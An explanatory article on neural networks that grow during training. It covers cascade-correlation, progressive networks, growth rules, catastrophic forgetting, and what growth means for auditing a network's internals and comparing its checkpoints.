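# Neural networks that grow during training: how they are built and how to audit them

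## What changes when a network grows

A growing neural network gains units, layers or whole sub-networks during training. For most networks, engineers instead choose the number of layers and the size of each layer before training, which then changes only the numbers stored inside that structure. Kong and Sutton (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, call this standard practice. Methods for growing networks have also existed for more than thirty years. Cascade-correlation, an algorithm from 1990, adds one unit at a time, and some recent language models gain depth by copying their existing layers.

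The structure of a growing network changes at every growth step, when new units or layers are added. People who audit a network (examine it to establish what it does and whether it is safe to use) often assume that its structure is fixed. It is not obvious how much this matters, partly because a network with a fixed structure also changes internally during training.

### Units, weights and checkpoints

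A unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, x). Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) uses "network architecture" to mean the fixed units, connections and nonlinear functions, with the parameter values left open.

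Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The basic procedure is gradient descent, which Radhakrishnan, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *When less is more*, write in one line:

p ← p − η · ∂L/∂p

Here p is any parameter, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The derivative gives the change in the loss for a small increase in p, so the rule moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the parameters.

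A network with 2 inputs, 2 hidden units and 1 output has 9 parameters. Each hidden unit has 2 weights and a bias, for 6 parameters across the two units, and the output has 2 weights and a bias, for 3 more. Ye's counting rule, simplified to one hidden layer, gives the same total with the formula (d + 1)m + (m + 1), where d is the number of inputs and m is the number of hidden units. A third hidden unit adds 2 incoming weights, a bias and 1 outgoing weight, which raises the total to 13.

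The nine parameters are the coordinates of a point in nine-dimensional space. Training moves the point within that space, so anyone can subtract the first checkpoint from the last to see how far each weight has moved, or average the two. Once the network has grown to 13 parameters, its checkpoints can't be compared with the earlier ones in this way until someone specifies which of the 13 parameters continue which of the 9. This matching is trivial in the toy case but takes more bookkeeping in a real network. *GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) describes how adding units to a layer adds rows to that layer's weight matrix and columns to the next layer's, so one insertion changes the shape of two matrices.

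The loss assigns a height to every point in the space, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that this landscape also gains dimensions as units are added. The old point has no single natural place in the new space. If the third unit's outgoing weight is 0, its other three parameters don't affect the output, so a single point in nine dimensions has a three-dimensional family of equivalents in thirteen. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for critical points, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops. When a network is widened by K units, one critical point of the narrow network becomes a K-dimensional flat space of critical points.

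### Inside a transformer

The language models that come up later are transformers, and three of their parts matter for growth. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, give the standard account. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a running vector, and these vectors together form the residual stream. Every layer calculates something from the stream and adds the result back to it:

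stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

Several attention heads run in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head computes how much weight one position in the text should give to the others, then moves information between positions accordingly. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network of the kind just described, with one hidden layer, that processes each position separately. When researchers refer to a transformer's neurons, they usually mean the hidden units of its MLPs.

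The stream at the end is the original input vector plus the output of every layer. (The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step.) An extra layer adds one more term to this sum and leaves the vector with the same number of entries, which makes it easier to deepen a transformer. The new layer also changes the input of every layer after it, unless its output is zero.

### Four decisions

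A growth rule has to settle four things:

- when to insert new units or layers, for instance on a preset schedule or whenever the loss stops falling;
- where to put them, either as extra units in an existing layer (width growth) or as new layers (depth growth);
- what initial weights to give them: random numbers, zeros, copies of existing weights or something calculated;
- whether the old weights keep training or stay frozen at their present values.

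Evci and colleagues list the first three questions as when, where and how to grow a network, and the same three appear across the literature. *Topological derivative approach for deep neural network architecture adaptation* (2025) argues that most work on these questions concerns width, and that relatively little answers them properly for depth. The questions can't always be separated. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for example, make network size a trainable parameter, so gradient descent determines when the network grows along with everything else.

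The initial weights of new units can determine whether growth has any effect. de Lambilly and Duffner (2026), in *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning*, grow image classifiers under a penalty on the number of weights in use. They first set the weights from new units to old ones to zero, which protects the trained part from meaningless signals. The network then discarded all the new units, because they added to the penalty and contributed nothing yet. Random weights worked better because they disturbed the old units, so training had to make the new ones useful. Most growth rules have no such penalty, and Evci and colleagues treat an unchanged output as a desirable property. Rules that copy whole layers also have to handle the optimiser state, meaning the running averages that a training algorithm such as Adam stores for each weight. *UpLoop* (2026) describes a procedure that copies these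 along with the weights.

What happens to the old weights gets less attention than the other choices. In a review of earlier methods, *Self-Expanding Neural Networks* (2023) notes only that several of them either freeze old units or continue training from their present values. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. Kong and Sutton trained networks on a long sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of 10,000 images in a different way, and added one hidden unit per task. Accuracy declined over the sequence when they froze the incoming weights of the earlier hidden units, but stayed high when they let every weight keep training. Their explanation is that freezing forces the network to keep using features that no longer fit the current task. Freezing is attractive to an auditor because a frozen unit keeps computing the same function of its inputs, but it lowered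 accuracy in this experiment, which tested only small networks on one family of tasks.

### Reasons to grow

One reason to grow a network is that nobody knows the right size in advance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that designers choose layer sizes by trial and error. In their experiments on four small regression and classification problems with 40 data points each, a network fixed at the final size had a mean test loss between 1.2 and 4.7 times that of the growing one. They attribute this to the smaller network having fewer local minima to get stuck in. The advantage doesn't hold generally. In the smaller of Evci and colleagues' two test settings, every growing method did worse than the full-size network trained from scratch.

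For language models, the main reason to grow a network is to save training compute. Early training steps on a small network take fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs). A network that starts at about half its final FLOPs per step and grows at an even rate uses about three quarters of the FLOPs of full-size training, which matches the 75% that Evci and colleagues report for their toy setting. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) estimate similar savings for models that gain layers by copying, at 26% for 3 billion parameters and 22% for two smaller sizes. These savings apply only to training, because the finished model takes as much compute to run as one that had its full depth throughout.

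Networks also grow because new tasks arrive. Training on a new task can overwrite what a network learned on an old one (catastrophic forgetting), and a long run of tasks can reduce its ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity). The fixed networks in Kong and Sutton's experiment lost plasticity, and their accuracy peaked early and then fell. New units add capacity that earlier tasks haven't used.

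### Pruning, routing and looping

Pruning starts with a large network and removes weights or units that contribute little. De Lambilly and Duffner call growing the exact opposite of pruning, though their method alternates the two. Kong and Sutton call networks that both grow and shrink "elastic". Like growing, pruning changes the dimension of the parameter space, but an auditor can keep a record of it more easily because every surviving unit was in the original network.

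A mixture-of-experts model is a fixed network unless someone adds an expert during training. It replaces an MLP block with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Different tokens therefore pass through different weights, but all the experts exist from the first training step and the parameter count stays the same.

Looped networks cause the most confusion because they resemble depth-grown ones inside. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, with the same weights each time. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. One of its looped models runs 4 distinct layers 6 times, for an effective depth of 24. In a depth-grown model, the copied layers start out identical but have separate weights, which diverge during training. Kapl and colleagues also stress that growing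 changes the training procedure and not the final weight structure. Anyone who receives only the finished model therefore gets a network of the same shape as one trained at full depth from the start. The two ideas can be combined, as in *UpLoop*, which uses growth by copying to train a looped model.

### What an audit relies on

Some audit evidence is behavioural, meaning that it comes from giving the network inputs and studying its outputs. The rest comes from inside the network, often through probes and ablations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a component and measure what gets worse.

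Both kinds of evidence need a stable reference. Suppose an auditor finds that a certain head in layer 12 matters for copying names, and engineers then duplicate a four-layer block somewhere below it. The head is now in layer 16, and "layer 12" refers to a different layer. A probe trained on the old layer 12 will still run on the new one without an error, because the residual stream has the same width, but its output may no longer be meaningful. The auditor also needs comparable checkpoints, because people often want to know what changed between two versions of a model. Test results also have to describe the network in use, and those obtained before a growth step describe a smaller network. Even if the added layers leave every output unchanged at first, further training will change the outputs.

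Whether a growing network is harder to audit than a fixed one has to be judged against real fixed networks, whose units also change roles during training. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed a fixed model with 1.5 billion parameters through 35 checkpoints, covering almost all of its training. For each of 169 constructs of the Python programming language, he identified the carriers, the 5% of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons that responded most to that construct. All 169 sets of carriers were still changing at the last checkpoint, about two trillion tokens into training.

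The network's behaviour had settled long before. Wilam measured the loss at points where the grammar of 16 constructs dictates what comes next, and it reached its floor within the first 4% of training. In the final model, ablating the current set of carriers raised the loss by 0.40 nats (the unit of the loss) more than ablating a random set of equal size. Ablating the set identified at the 4% mark raised it by 0.14, which he could not distinguish from chance. An auditor who had listed the important neurons early on would have had a nearly useless list by the end of training, even though no growth step had taken place.

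This result comes from one code model and one definition of a carrier, and not everything in the model drifted. A probe could identify the constructs almost perfectly at all three trained checkpoints tested. But the result is enough to rule out the simple claim that units have permanent roles in a fixed network and lose them because of growth. A growing network is fixed between growth steps, so it presumably drifts in the same way, and the insertions add further changes.

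A fixed network does guarantee that each neuron keeps its slot. Neuron 4,017 of layer 12 occupies the same position in the same matrix at every checkpoint, even if what it responds to changes, which is why Wilam could count how many neurons had left a set. Growth removes this guarantee unless somebody keeps a lineage, a record of which earlier unit, head or layer each present one came from. Some methods compare checkpoints without relying on slots. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes one that learns a single set of features from the activations of several checkpoints at once, with separate encoding and decoding weights for each checkpoint. It is therefore worth testing how much harder growth makes it to compare checkpoints than drift already does, and how much of that added difficulty a good lineage removes.

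## Adding and freezing one unit at a time: cascade-correlation

Cascade-correlation adds hidden units one at a time and never changes a unit's incoming weights after installing it. Fahlman and Lebiere (1990) introduced it at Carnegie Mellon University in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* to make training faster. It is also a good first case for an auditor, because freezing these weights removes the drift that would otherwise be confused with the effects of growth.

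### The moving target problem

Standard training relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the outputs to find how each weight should change. All the weights then change at once. Each hidden unit is therefore learning to correct an error that depends on all the other units, which are changing too. Fahlman and Lebiere called this the moving target problem. They thought it was one of two main reasons backpropagation is slow, along with the difficulty of choosing a good step size.

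Their clearest illustration is the "herd effect". Suppose a task has two parts, A and B, and any hidden unit could learn either. If A causes more of the error, gradient descent pushes all the units towards A. Once they have solved it, most of the remaining error comes from B, so they all shift towards B and the error on A returns. The units usually divide between A and B eventually, but this can take a long time. Random initial weights make the units differ at first, though Fahlman and Lebiere say the differences tend to fade during training. Their remedy was to let only one hidden unit change at a time. Avoiding the herd effect plausibly explains why their method is fast, but their experiments compare whole algorithms and don't isolate this effect.

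Other researchers had already built networks that grew. In 1986 Gallant described several ways to construct networks from perceptrons, which are units with a simple threshold. One of them, the "inverted pyramid", became deeper as it learned and froze each unit after installing it, but Gallant worked mostly on models with randomly generated hidden units. Ash (1989), in *Dynamic node creation in backpropagation networks*, added units one at a time to the hidden layers of an ordinary network. According to the textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), Ash's method added a unit when the error levelled off, then gave the network time to adapt before adding another. In many cases the method found the smallest network known to solve the problem. But ordinary backpropagation continued throughout, so each unit's target kept moving as the other units changed. Prechelt (1996), in *Investigation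 of the CasCor Family of Learning Algorithms*, says that adding units in this way severely disturbs training. He was no more positive about splitting existing units in two, which Wynne-Jones proposed in *Node Splitting*.

### The algorithm

The network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden units. Training then repeats the following cycle:

1. Train the weights into the output units until the error has stopped falling for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data). If the error is now low enough, stop.
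2. Create a pool of candidate units with different random weights. Fahlman and Lebiere typically used four to eight. Each candidate receives all the network's inputs and the output of every existing hidden unit, but has no connection to the output units yet.
3. Train the incoming weights of each candidate so that its output varies as closely as possible with the remaining error. Nothing in the network itself changes during this step.
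4. When the candidates stop improving, install the best one, discard the others and freeze its incoming weights for good.
5. Connect the new unit to the outputs and return to step 1, which retrains all the output weights, old and new.

Each new hidden unit receives the outputs of all the earlier ones, so it forms its own layer. In a network with two inputs, the tenth hidden unit has 12 incoming weights: two from the inputs, nine from earlier hidden units and a bias. The algorithm trains only one layer of weights at a time, so it never has to pass errors backwards through the hidden units. It can also calculate each frozen unit's output once per training example and store it.

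The score in step 3 is

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚ,ₒ − Ēₒ) |

Here Vₚ is the candidate's output on training pattern p, and Eₚ,ₒ is the remaining error at output o (output minus target). V̄ and Ēₒ are their averages over all patterns. The inner sum is far from zero when the candidate's output is reliably high, or reliably low, on the patterns where the error is high. Strictly, this is a covariance, because it leaves out the normalisation that a correlation needs. Fahlman and Lebiere tried a true correlation in early versions and found that the covariance worked better in most situations.

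The formula uses the absolute value of each covariance because the sign doesn't matter. A negative outgoing weight will correct the error if the candidate's output is high where the network's output is too high, and a positive weight will if the network's output is too low there. The absolute value is taken separately for each output, so one unit can get credit for reducing opposite errors at two outputs. Otherwise, the two covariances would cancel and a useful candidate could score close to zero.

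To increase S, the program needs its derivative with respect to each incoming weight wᵢ:

∂S/∂wᵢ = Σₚ,ₒ σₒ (Eₚ,ₒ − Ēₒ) f′ₚ Iᵢ,ₚ

Here σₒ is the sign of the covariance at output o, f′ₚ is the slope of the candidate's activation function on pattern p, and Iᵢ,ₚ is the input that arrives through weight i. Fahlman and Lebiere used this derivative in quickprop, an algorithm Fahlman had developed earlier. For each weight, quickprop fits a parabola to the error, using the slopes from two successive steps, and moves the weight to the parabola's minimum, or to its maximum when maximising S.

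### XOR by hand

In the XOR task, the output should be +1 if two inputs differ and −1 if they match. The target averages zero and has no correlation with either input, so the best linear fit outputs 0 on every pattern, which leaves a residual error of size 1 on each.

A candidate with the output V = exp(−(x₁ + x₂)²/2) is a Gaussian unit, whose output peaks when its summed input is zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target | Residual (output − target) | V |
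|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.135 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.135 |

The mean of V is 0.568, so V is 0.432 above its mean when the inputs differ and 0.432 below when they match. The mean residual is zero. Each row therefore contributes −0.432 to the inner sum, so the total is −1.73 and S is 1.73.

The covariance is negative, so the outgoing weight should be positive. A linear output unit that calculates 2.313V − 1.313 gives +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match, which solves the task exactly. XOR is the two-input case of the parity problem, where the network must determine whether an odd number of its inputs are on. In five trials on XOR, Fahlman and Lebiere's program added one Gaussian unit each time and needed 24 epochs on average.

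### Results on spirals and parity

Their main benchmark, the two-spirals problem, was harder. It has 194 points in a plane, half on each of two interlocking spirals that circle the origin three times. The network must identify which spiral a point is on from its two coordinates. Fahlman and Lebiere ran cascade-correlation 100 times with a pool of eight candidates. All the runs succeeded, in 1,700 epochs on average, and the finished networks had 12 to 19 hidden units, with a mean of 15.2.

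The best earlier result came from Lang and Witbrock, whose fixed network of 15 hidden units took about 8,000 epochs with quickprop and 20,000 with standard backpropagation. An epoch of cascade-correlation also takes less computation, since it has no backward pass and the network is small for much of the run. To account for this, Fahlman and Lebiere counted connection crossings, the number of times the program multiplies a value or an error by a weight and adds the result to a total. An average run of cascade-correlation needed about 19 million, compared with 438 million for quickprop and 1.1 billion for backpropagation.

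This comparison is less reliable than it looks. The quickprop figure averages only three runs, which took 4,500, 6,800 and 12,300 epochs, according to *Two Spirals*, a benchmark file that Fahlman maintained. The file also lists a later result by Russell Leighton, who trained a network of the same shape in about 4,000 epochs with a lightly modified form of backpropagation, though some of his other runs got stuck. His result works out at roughly 215 million crossings, still about 11 times as many as cascade-correlation needed. Cascade-correlation also did well on a version with four times as many points, averaging 2,262 epochs over eight runs, while backpropagation took 64,000. Reed and Marks caution that the problem isn't representative of most real ones.

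The parity results are more mixed. With Gaussian hidden units, cascade-correlation's average training time rose from 24 epochs for two inputs to 357 for eight, and the eight-input networks had only four or five hidden units. On eight inputs, standard backpropagation took about 2,000 epochs, but Fahlman and Lebiere also report that quickprop took only about 86, in a fixed network with 16 hidden units. Cascade-correlation built a much smaller network than the one quickprop trained, but took about four times as many epochs.

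They used ten-input parity to test generalisation. This is a hard test because changing any one input reverses the correct answer, so a method that copies the answer of the most similar training example gets nearly everything wrong. Four networks trained on half of the 1,024 patterns had error rates of 1.8% to 6.2% on the other half. Four more networks trained on a quarter had error rates of 6.4% to 14.4%.

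### Criticisms and variants

Several later criticisms concern the score S. Maximising covariance with the error isn't the same as minimising the error. For XOR, for example, if both incoming weights of the candidate are w, then S = 2(1 − exp(−2w²)). This is 1.73 at w = 1 and 1.999 at w = 2, so training would keep enlarging the weights even though w = 1 already allows an exact solution. Hwang, You and colleagues (1996), in *The cascade-correlation learning*, argue that the criterion tends to produce saturated hidden units, which stay near the extremes of their output range. Such units suit yes-or-no classification better than regression, where the network has to output an exact quantity. Prechelt similarly argues that a candidate can raise S by responding strongly even where the error is small, so the network tends to overcorrect. Reed and Marks note that saturation also has an advantage,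 because small amounts of noise in the input barely change a saturated unit's output.

The obvious alternative is to train candidates to reduce the error directly. Fahlman did this in Cascade2, an unpublished successor, and Prechelt tested a similar version in a study of 8,524 training runs on 42 datasets. Error minimisation did significantly better on four of the 12 regression datasets and covariance on two, with no significant difference on the other six. Across all 42 datasets, covariance did better on 12 and error minimisation on six. The theoretical objection to S is sound, but it seems to matter less in practice than one would expect. Prechelt suggests that covariance did well in classification because candidates trained on it converge faster.

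Another complaint was that the networks were too deep. Baluja and Fahlman (1994), in *Reducing Network Depth in the Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, responded by splitting the candidate pool into "descendants" and "siblings". Descendants receive the outputs of all the existing hidden units, as before, and start a new layer if they win. Siblings receive nothing from the deepest layer and join it if they win. Multiplying the descendants' scores by a penalty factor favours shallower networks. On the two-spirals problem, a factor of 0.8 reduced the average depth from 13.4 hidden layers to 7.3, with about one extra unit. A factor of 0.2 reduced it to 2 layers, but the number of hidden units rose to 38.5 and the number of connections tripled. The change didn't consistently reduce the number of weights or improve generalisation.

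It isn't clear that the cascade is needed. Sjøgaard argued in 1991 for putting all the hidden units in a single layer, while Fahlman held that cascading was important for some problems and harmless for the rest. Prechelt compared the two arrangements, using error minimisation for both, and found no significant difference on 26 of 42 datasets. The single layer was significantly better on 10 and the cascade on six, so cascading seems slightly less harmless than Fahlman claimed.

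For auditing, the most important criticism is that freezing makes early mistakes permanent. A candidate pool lowers the risk of installing a useless unit, but the program still needs a rule for when to stop training the candidates. Prechelt saw candidates make almost no progress for ten epochs and then suddenly improve. He thought Fahlman's waiting period of 12 epochs was too short for many real datasets and used 40. If training stops too early, a half-trained unit stays in the network permanently, and every later unit receives its output.

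Kwok and Yeung (1993), in *Experimental analysis of input weight freezing in constructive neural networks*, found the existing evidence on freezing inconclusive because its effect varied with the type of problem. In their own experiments, on networks with one hidden layer, they found several drawbacks to freezing. Kwok and Yeung (1994), in *Constructive neural networks*, partly defended it by reporting a proof that a network built with frozen incoming weights can still approximate any function in a broad class, provided it uses their own training objective in place of S. Enough new units can therefore make up for poor early ones, but the proof doesn't establish how many are needed. *RGANN* (2010) proposes a compromise in which all the units keep training and each one freezes only when its output has nearly stopped changing.

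### What an auditor can read from frozen units

Freezing preserves more here than in most networks, because each hidden unit receives input only from the network's inputs and other frozen units. A given network input therefore produces the same output from that unit at every later checkpoint. An accurate description of what hidden unit 3 responds to stays accurate, unlike an early list of important neurons in Wilam's code model. The lineage is also trivial to trace, because units are numbered in the order they were inserted.

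Checkpoints are also easy to compare, even though the network grows between them. If an auditor treats a unit that didn't exist yet as having an outgoing weight of zero, two checkpoints differ only in their output weights. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Cascading Networks* (2022) uses this. Its output layer is linear and its older units are frozen, so adding up the output weights from earlier stages gives the sum of the network's outputs at those stages. Adding up the weights of ordinary checkpoints doesn't give the sum of their outputs.

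The units also show how the network was built. Fahlman and Lebiere published pictures of a 12-unit spiral network at each stage of its growth, showing the network's output and the next unit's response. The first six units follow the inner one and a half turns of the spirals, each wrapping a little further around the origin than the one before. The later units correct the remaining patches of error. With only the finished network and the training data, an auditor could make similar pictures by deleting the later units and refitting the output weights, which would roughly recover the error that each unit originally trained on.

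This record is limited because the output weights continue to change. A unit can become more or less important to the network while its own response stays the same, so old test results still become outdated. Fahlman and Lebiere say that if training on new data alters the output weights, returning to the original problem quickly restores them, but they report no experiment on this. A unit that never changes can also be hard to understand. The twelfth unit in a spiral network combines the outputs of 11 others, and Baluja and Fahlman acknowledge that the networks' depth and the number of connections into each unit make later units hard to interpret.

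The other difficulty is that the same procedure can produce a different architecture each time. Fahlman and Lebiere's 100 spiral runs differed only in their random starting weights. The most common sizes were 14 and 16 hidden units, with 24 runs each, and two networks picked at random from the 100 have the same number of hidden units about 17% of the time. Counting biases, a 12-unit network has 117 weights and a 19-unit one has 250. The spread can be much wider on real data. On one version of a cancer classification task, Prechelt's cascading networks had from 0 to 60 hidden units, averaging 15. He took this as a sign that the algorithm can't reliably find the right size.

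A network's size may also be related to its accuracy. Of the four networks trained on half of the ten-input parity patterns, the two with seven hidden units had error rates of about 6%, while the one with four had 1.8% and the one with five had 2.7%. Four runs are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to test each network separately rather than approve the training procedure after one good run.

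Fixed networks have a similar problem. Two training runs that start from different random weights produce different hidden units, and unit 5 in one run has no particular relation to unit 5 in the other. Cascade-correlation networks may be easier to compare across runs, because the first hidden unit always trains on the error left by a network with no hidden units, and that error should be nearly the same in every run. Later units have less in common, since each depends on the ones installed before it.

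Differently shaped networks can solve a problem in similar ways. Some psychologists who used cascade-correlation to model how children's abilities develop needed to know what their networks had learned. In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman point out that the usual method of studying hidden activations misses much of what happens in these networks, because many connections bypass the hidden layers. They instead studied contributions, each of which is the activation of an input or hidden unit multiplied by its weight to an output, with the sign adjusted to show whether it pushes the output towards the target. They analyzed these contributions with principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation. On a version of XOR with 100 points, three networks of different sizes made the same distinctions between inputs.

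The method didn't work as well on the spirals. It showed that the networks treated opposite points symmetrically, but not how they told one spiral from the other. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane found this distinction by leaving out the sign adjustment and no longer rescaling every contribution to the same variance. The rescaling had hidden differences in weight size. In one spiral network, two components together separated the spirals for all but 11 points on each. The other two networks gave essentially similar results, although the three varied in size from 12 to 16 hidden units. The networks are tiny and three per problem is a small sample, but the comparison worked without matching units across networks.

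## Adding a sub-network for each new task: progressive networks

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced progressive networks in 2016 so that a network could learn new tasks without losing what it had learned on old ones. The method freezes a complete network after each task and adds another beside it for the next, whereas cascade-correlation freezes one unit at a time while it learns a single task.

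### Catastrophic forgetting

A fixed network stores all its tasks in the same weights. When training moves to a new task, gradient descent lowers the loss on the new examples, and that loss doesn't measure performance on the old task. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1000. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

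A fixed-size network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, but only if it has spare capacity. In a second version of the experiment, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the old tasks from the copy and trained the model on those as well, which eliminated the forgetting. However, a model with 6 million parameters that had already trained on 100 billion tokens could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

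Some large models forget little even without a new sub-network for each task. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports this for pretrained models that control robots from images and instructions, when they learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning (training on rewards). The models did forget earlier tasks when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. Progressive networks come from an earlier period, when researchers mostly trained small networks from random weights.

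### Columns, lateral connections and adapters

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, call each sub-network a column. Column 1 is an ordinary network that learns task 1. When task 2 arrives, the training program freezes every weight in column 1 and adds column 2 with random weights. Each layer of column 2 receives the previous layer of its own column and, through lateral connections, the previous layer of column 1. In general, layer i of column k computes

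hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f( Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σⱼ Uᵢ⁽ᵏʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾ )

Here hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the vector of outputs from layer i of column k, and h₀ is the network's input. The matrix Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights within column k, and Uᵢ⁽ᵏʲ⁾ holds the lateral weights from column j into column k. The sum runs over the earlier columns, 1 to k − 1. The function f is max(0, x), and the equation leaves out biases. Training on task k updates all the W and U matrices for column k, which are then frozen.

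No term in the equation carries a signal from a later column to an earlier one, so column 1 gives the same output for a given input after the tenth column is added as it did before the second was. Fine-tuning also reuses old features, but it overwrites them.

In practice, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral matrices with adapters, which are small networks with one hidden layer. An adapter computes

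lateral input = U f( V α h_old )

where h_old joins together the outputs of all the earlier columns at the layer below. The learned factor α starts at a small random value and corrects for differences in scale. V compresses the long joined vector into a shorter one, and U passes the result into the new column. Adapters make the early stages of training better behaved, and they let the new column combine old features nonlinearly before using them.

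### The cost of more columns

At each layer after the first hidden layer, column k has k − 1 sets of lateral connections, so K columns have K(K − 1)/2 in total. Three columns have 3 sets, 10 have 45 and 20 have 190. The first hidden layer has none because every column reads the input directly. If all layers have the same width and use plain lateral matrices, a 10-column network has 55 weight matrices at each layer after the first, 5.5 times as many as ten separate networks.

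Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of parameters grows quadratically. They say that adapters keep the lateral parameters to roughly the size of the first column, but this seems too optimistic because the adapter's projection matrix V takes a longer input with every new column, so it keeps growing.

A progressive network also needs to be told which task it is working on. During training, a new column is added when the task changes. Afterwards, someone has to choose which column's output to use, a problem Rusu and colleagues left to future work. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) also assume that the task is known, and describe this assumption as usual in the field. It is harmless in an experiment where the researchers choose the game, but a deployed system would need an operator or a classifier to pick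 the column. An auditor would have to test this selector as well, because even a perfectly preserved column is useless if it is selected for the wrong task.

### Results on games

Rusu and colleagues tested their method with reinforcement learning in three settings. The easiest used versions of the Atari game Pong altered with noise, different colours, zooming or flipped screens. In the second, they trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest before moving to 12 other Atari games. The third was Labyrinth, a group of 3D mazes where the player collects good items and avoids bad ones.

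They measured the area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final score. In the table, 100% is the result of a single column trained only on the target game.

| Method | Pong variants, mean (median) | Atari, mean (median) | Labyrinth, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, only output layer fine-tuned | 35% (7%) | 41% (21%) | 88% (85%) |
| Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned | 181% (160%) | 133% (110%) | 235% (112%) |
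| Two columns, first one random and frozen | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |
| Progressive, 2 columns | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |
| Progressive, 3 columns | 222% (183%) | 140% (111%) | not tested |
| Progressive, 4 columns | not tested | 141% (116%) | not tested |

Progressive networks did better than full fine-tuning in most comparisons, but the medians are close. In Labyrinth, the mean scores are 491% for progressive networks and 235% for fine-tuning, while the medians are 115% and 112%, so a few mazes account for nearly all of the difference. Part of the gain also doesn't come from knowledge from earlier tasks, since a second column beside a frozen column of random weights beat training from scratch on Pong and Labyrinth, though not on Atari. Each result averages the best three of 25 runs with different settings, so these results don't represent a typical run.

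Progressive networks did less well in a later comparison by Malagón and colleagues, which used 20 robot-arm tasks (ten tasks, each appearing twice), ten modes of Space Invaders and seven modes of Freeway. Their average success rates were 0.41, 0.71 and 0.47, respectively. A much simpler method, which fine-tunes one network from task to task and saves a copy after each, scored 0.37, 0.99 and 0.81. The difference on the robot tasks is tiny compared with the spread between runs, but the saved copies did far better on both games. Saving copies also prevents forgetting, and storage grows only linearly with the number of tasks. Rusu and colleagues had considered this method, but objected that it doesn't settle which old network to start from. The later results suggest that the most recent one is often good enough.

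*Progress & Compress* (2018) adapts progressive networks so that they don't grow with each task. It uses just two columns, an active one for the current task and a "knowledge base" for everything earlier. The knowledge base stays fixed while the active column learns, and then trains in a separate phase to take in the new task. But because the knowledge base changes after every task, earlier test results for it can become outdated.

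### Measuring which old features a new column uses

Because the old columns stay intact, researchers can study what a new column reuses from them. Rusu and colleagues developed two measures of this reuse, an early example of analysis designed for a growing network.

Average perturbation sensitivity uses noise to measure how much a network depends on each column at a given layer. The researchers added random noise to one layer of one column, scaled to how much each feature normally varies, and found the noise variance σ² that halved the game score. A smaller variance means the network depends more on that column at that layer, so they took 1/σ² for each column and divided it by the total across columns. For example, if a variance of 0.5 in column 1 halves the score, but it takes a variance of 2 in column 2, the inverses are 2 and 0.5. Column 1 then has a sensitivity of 0.8 at that layer, and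 column 2 has 0.2.

This method was too slow to use widely, because each noise level requires playing the game repeatedly. Average Fisher sensitivity replaces the noise with a derivative. For each feature m, it calculates

F(m) = average of (∂ log π / ∂ĥₘ)²

where π is the probability that the network assigns to an action and ĥₘ is the feature's normalised activation. The average covers the situations and actions that come up when the trained network plays. F is large when a small change in the feature would change the network's choices a lot. Dividing by the total across columns again gives each column's share. The two measures gave very similar results on the Pong variants.

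When the second task was Pong flipped horizontally, the new column reused the old visual layers but relearned the fully connected layer, which handles the positions of the ball and paddle. For zoomed Pong, it reused only the lowest visual layer. When the task changed from clean to noisy Pong, the new column learned some new low-level visual features, but when it changed from noisy to clean, the column reused all of the old ones.

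On the Atari games, transfer worked best in networks that combined old features with new ones, and worst in networks that depended entirely on the old visual layers and learned no new ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that old features sometimes lead quickly to a poor solution, or are good enough that the player stops exploring. They also found that networks with more columns used a smaller proportion of the old features and depended less on the newest column's own features, so much of the added capacity seems to be wasted.

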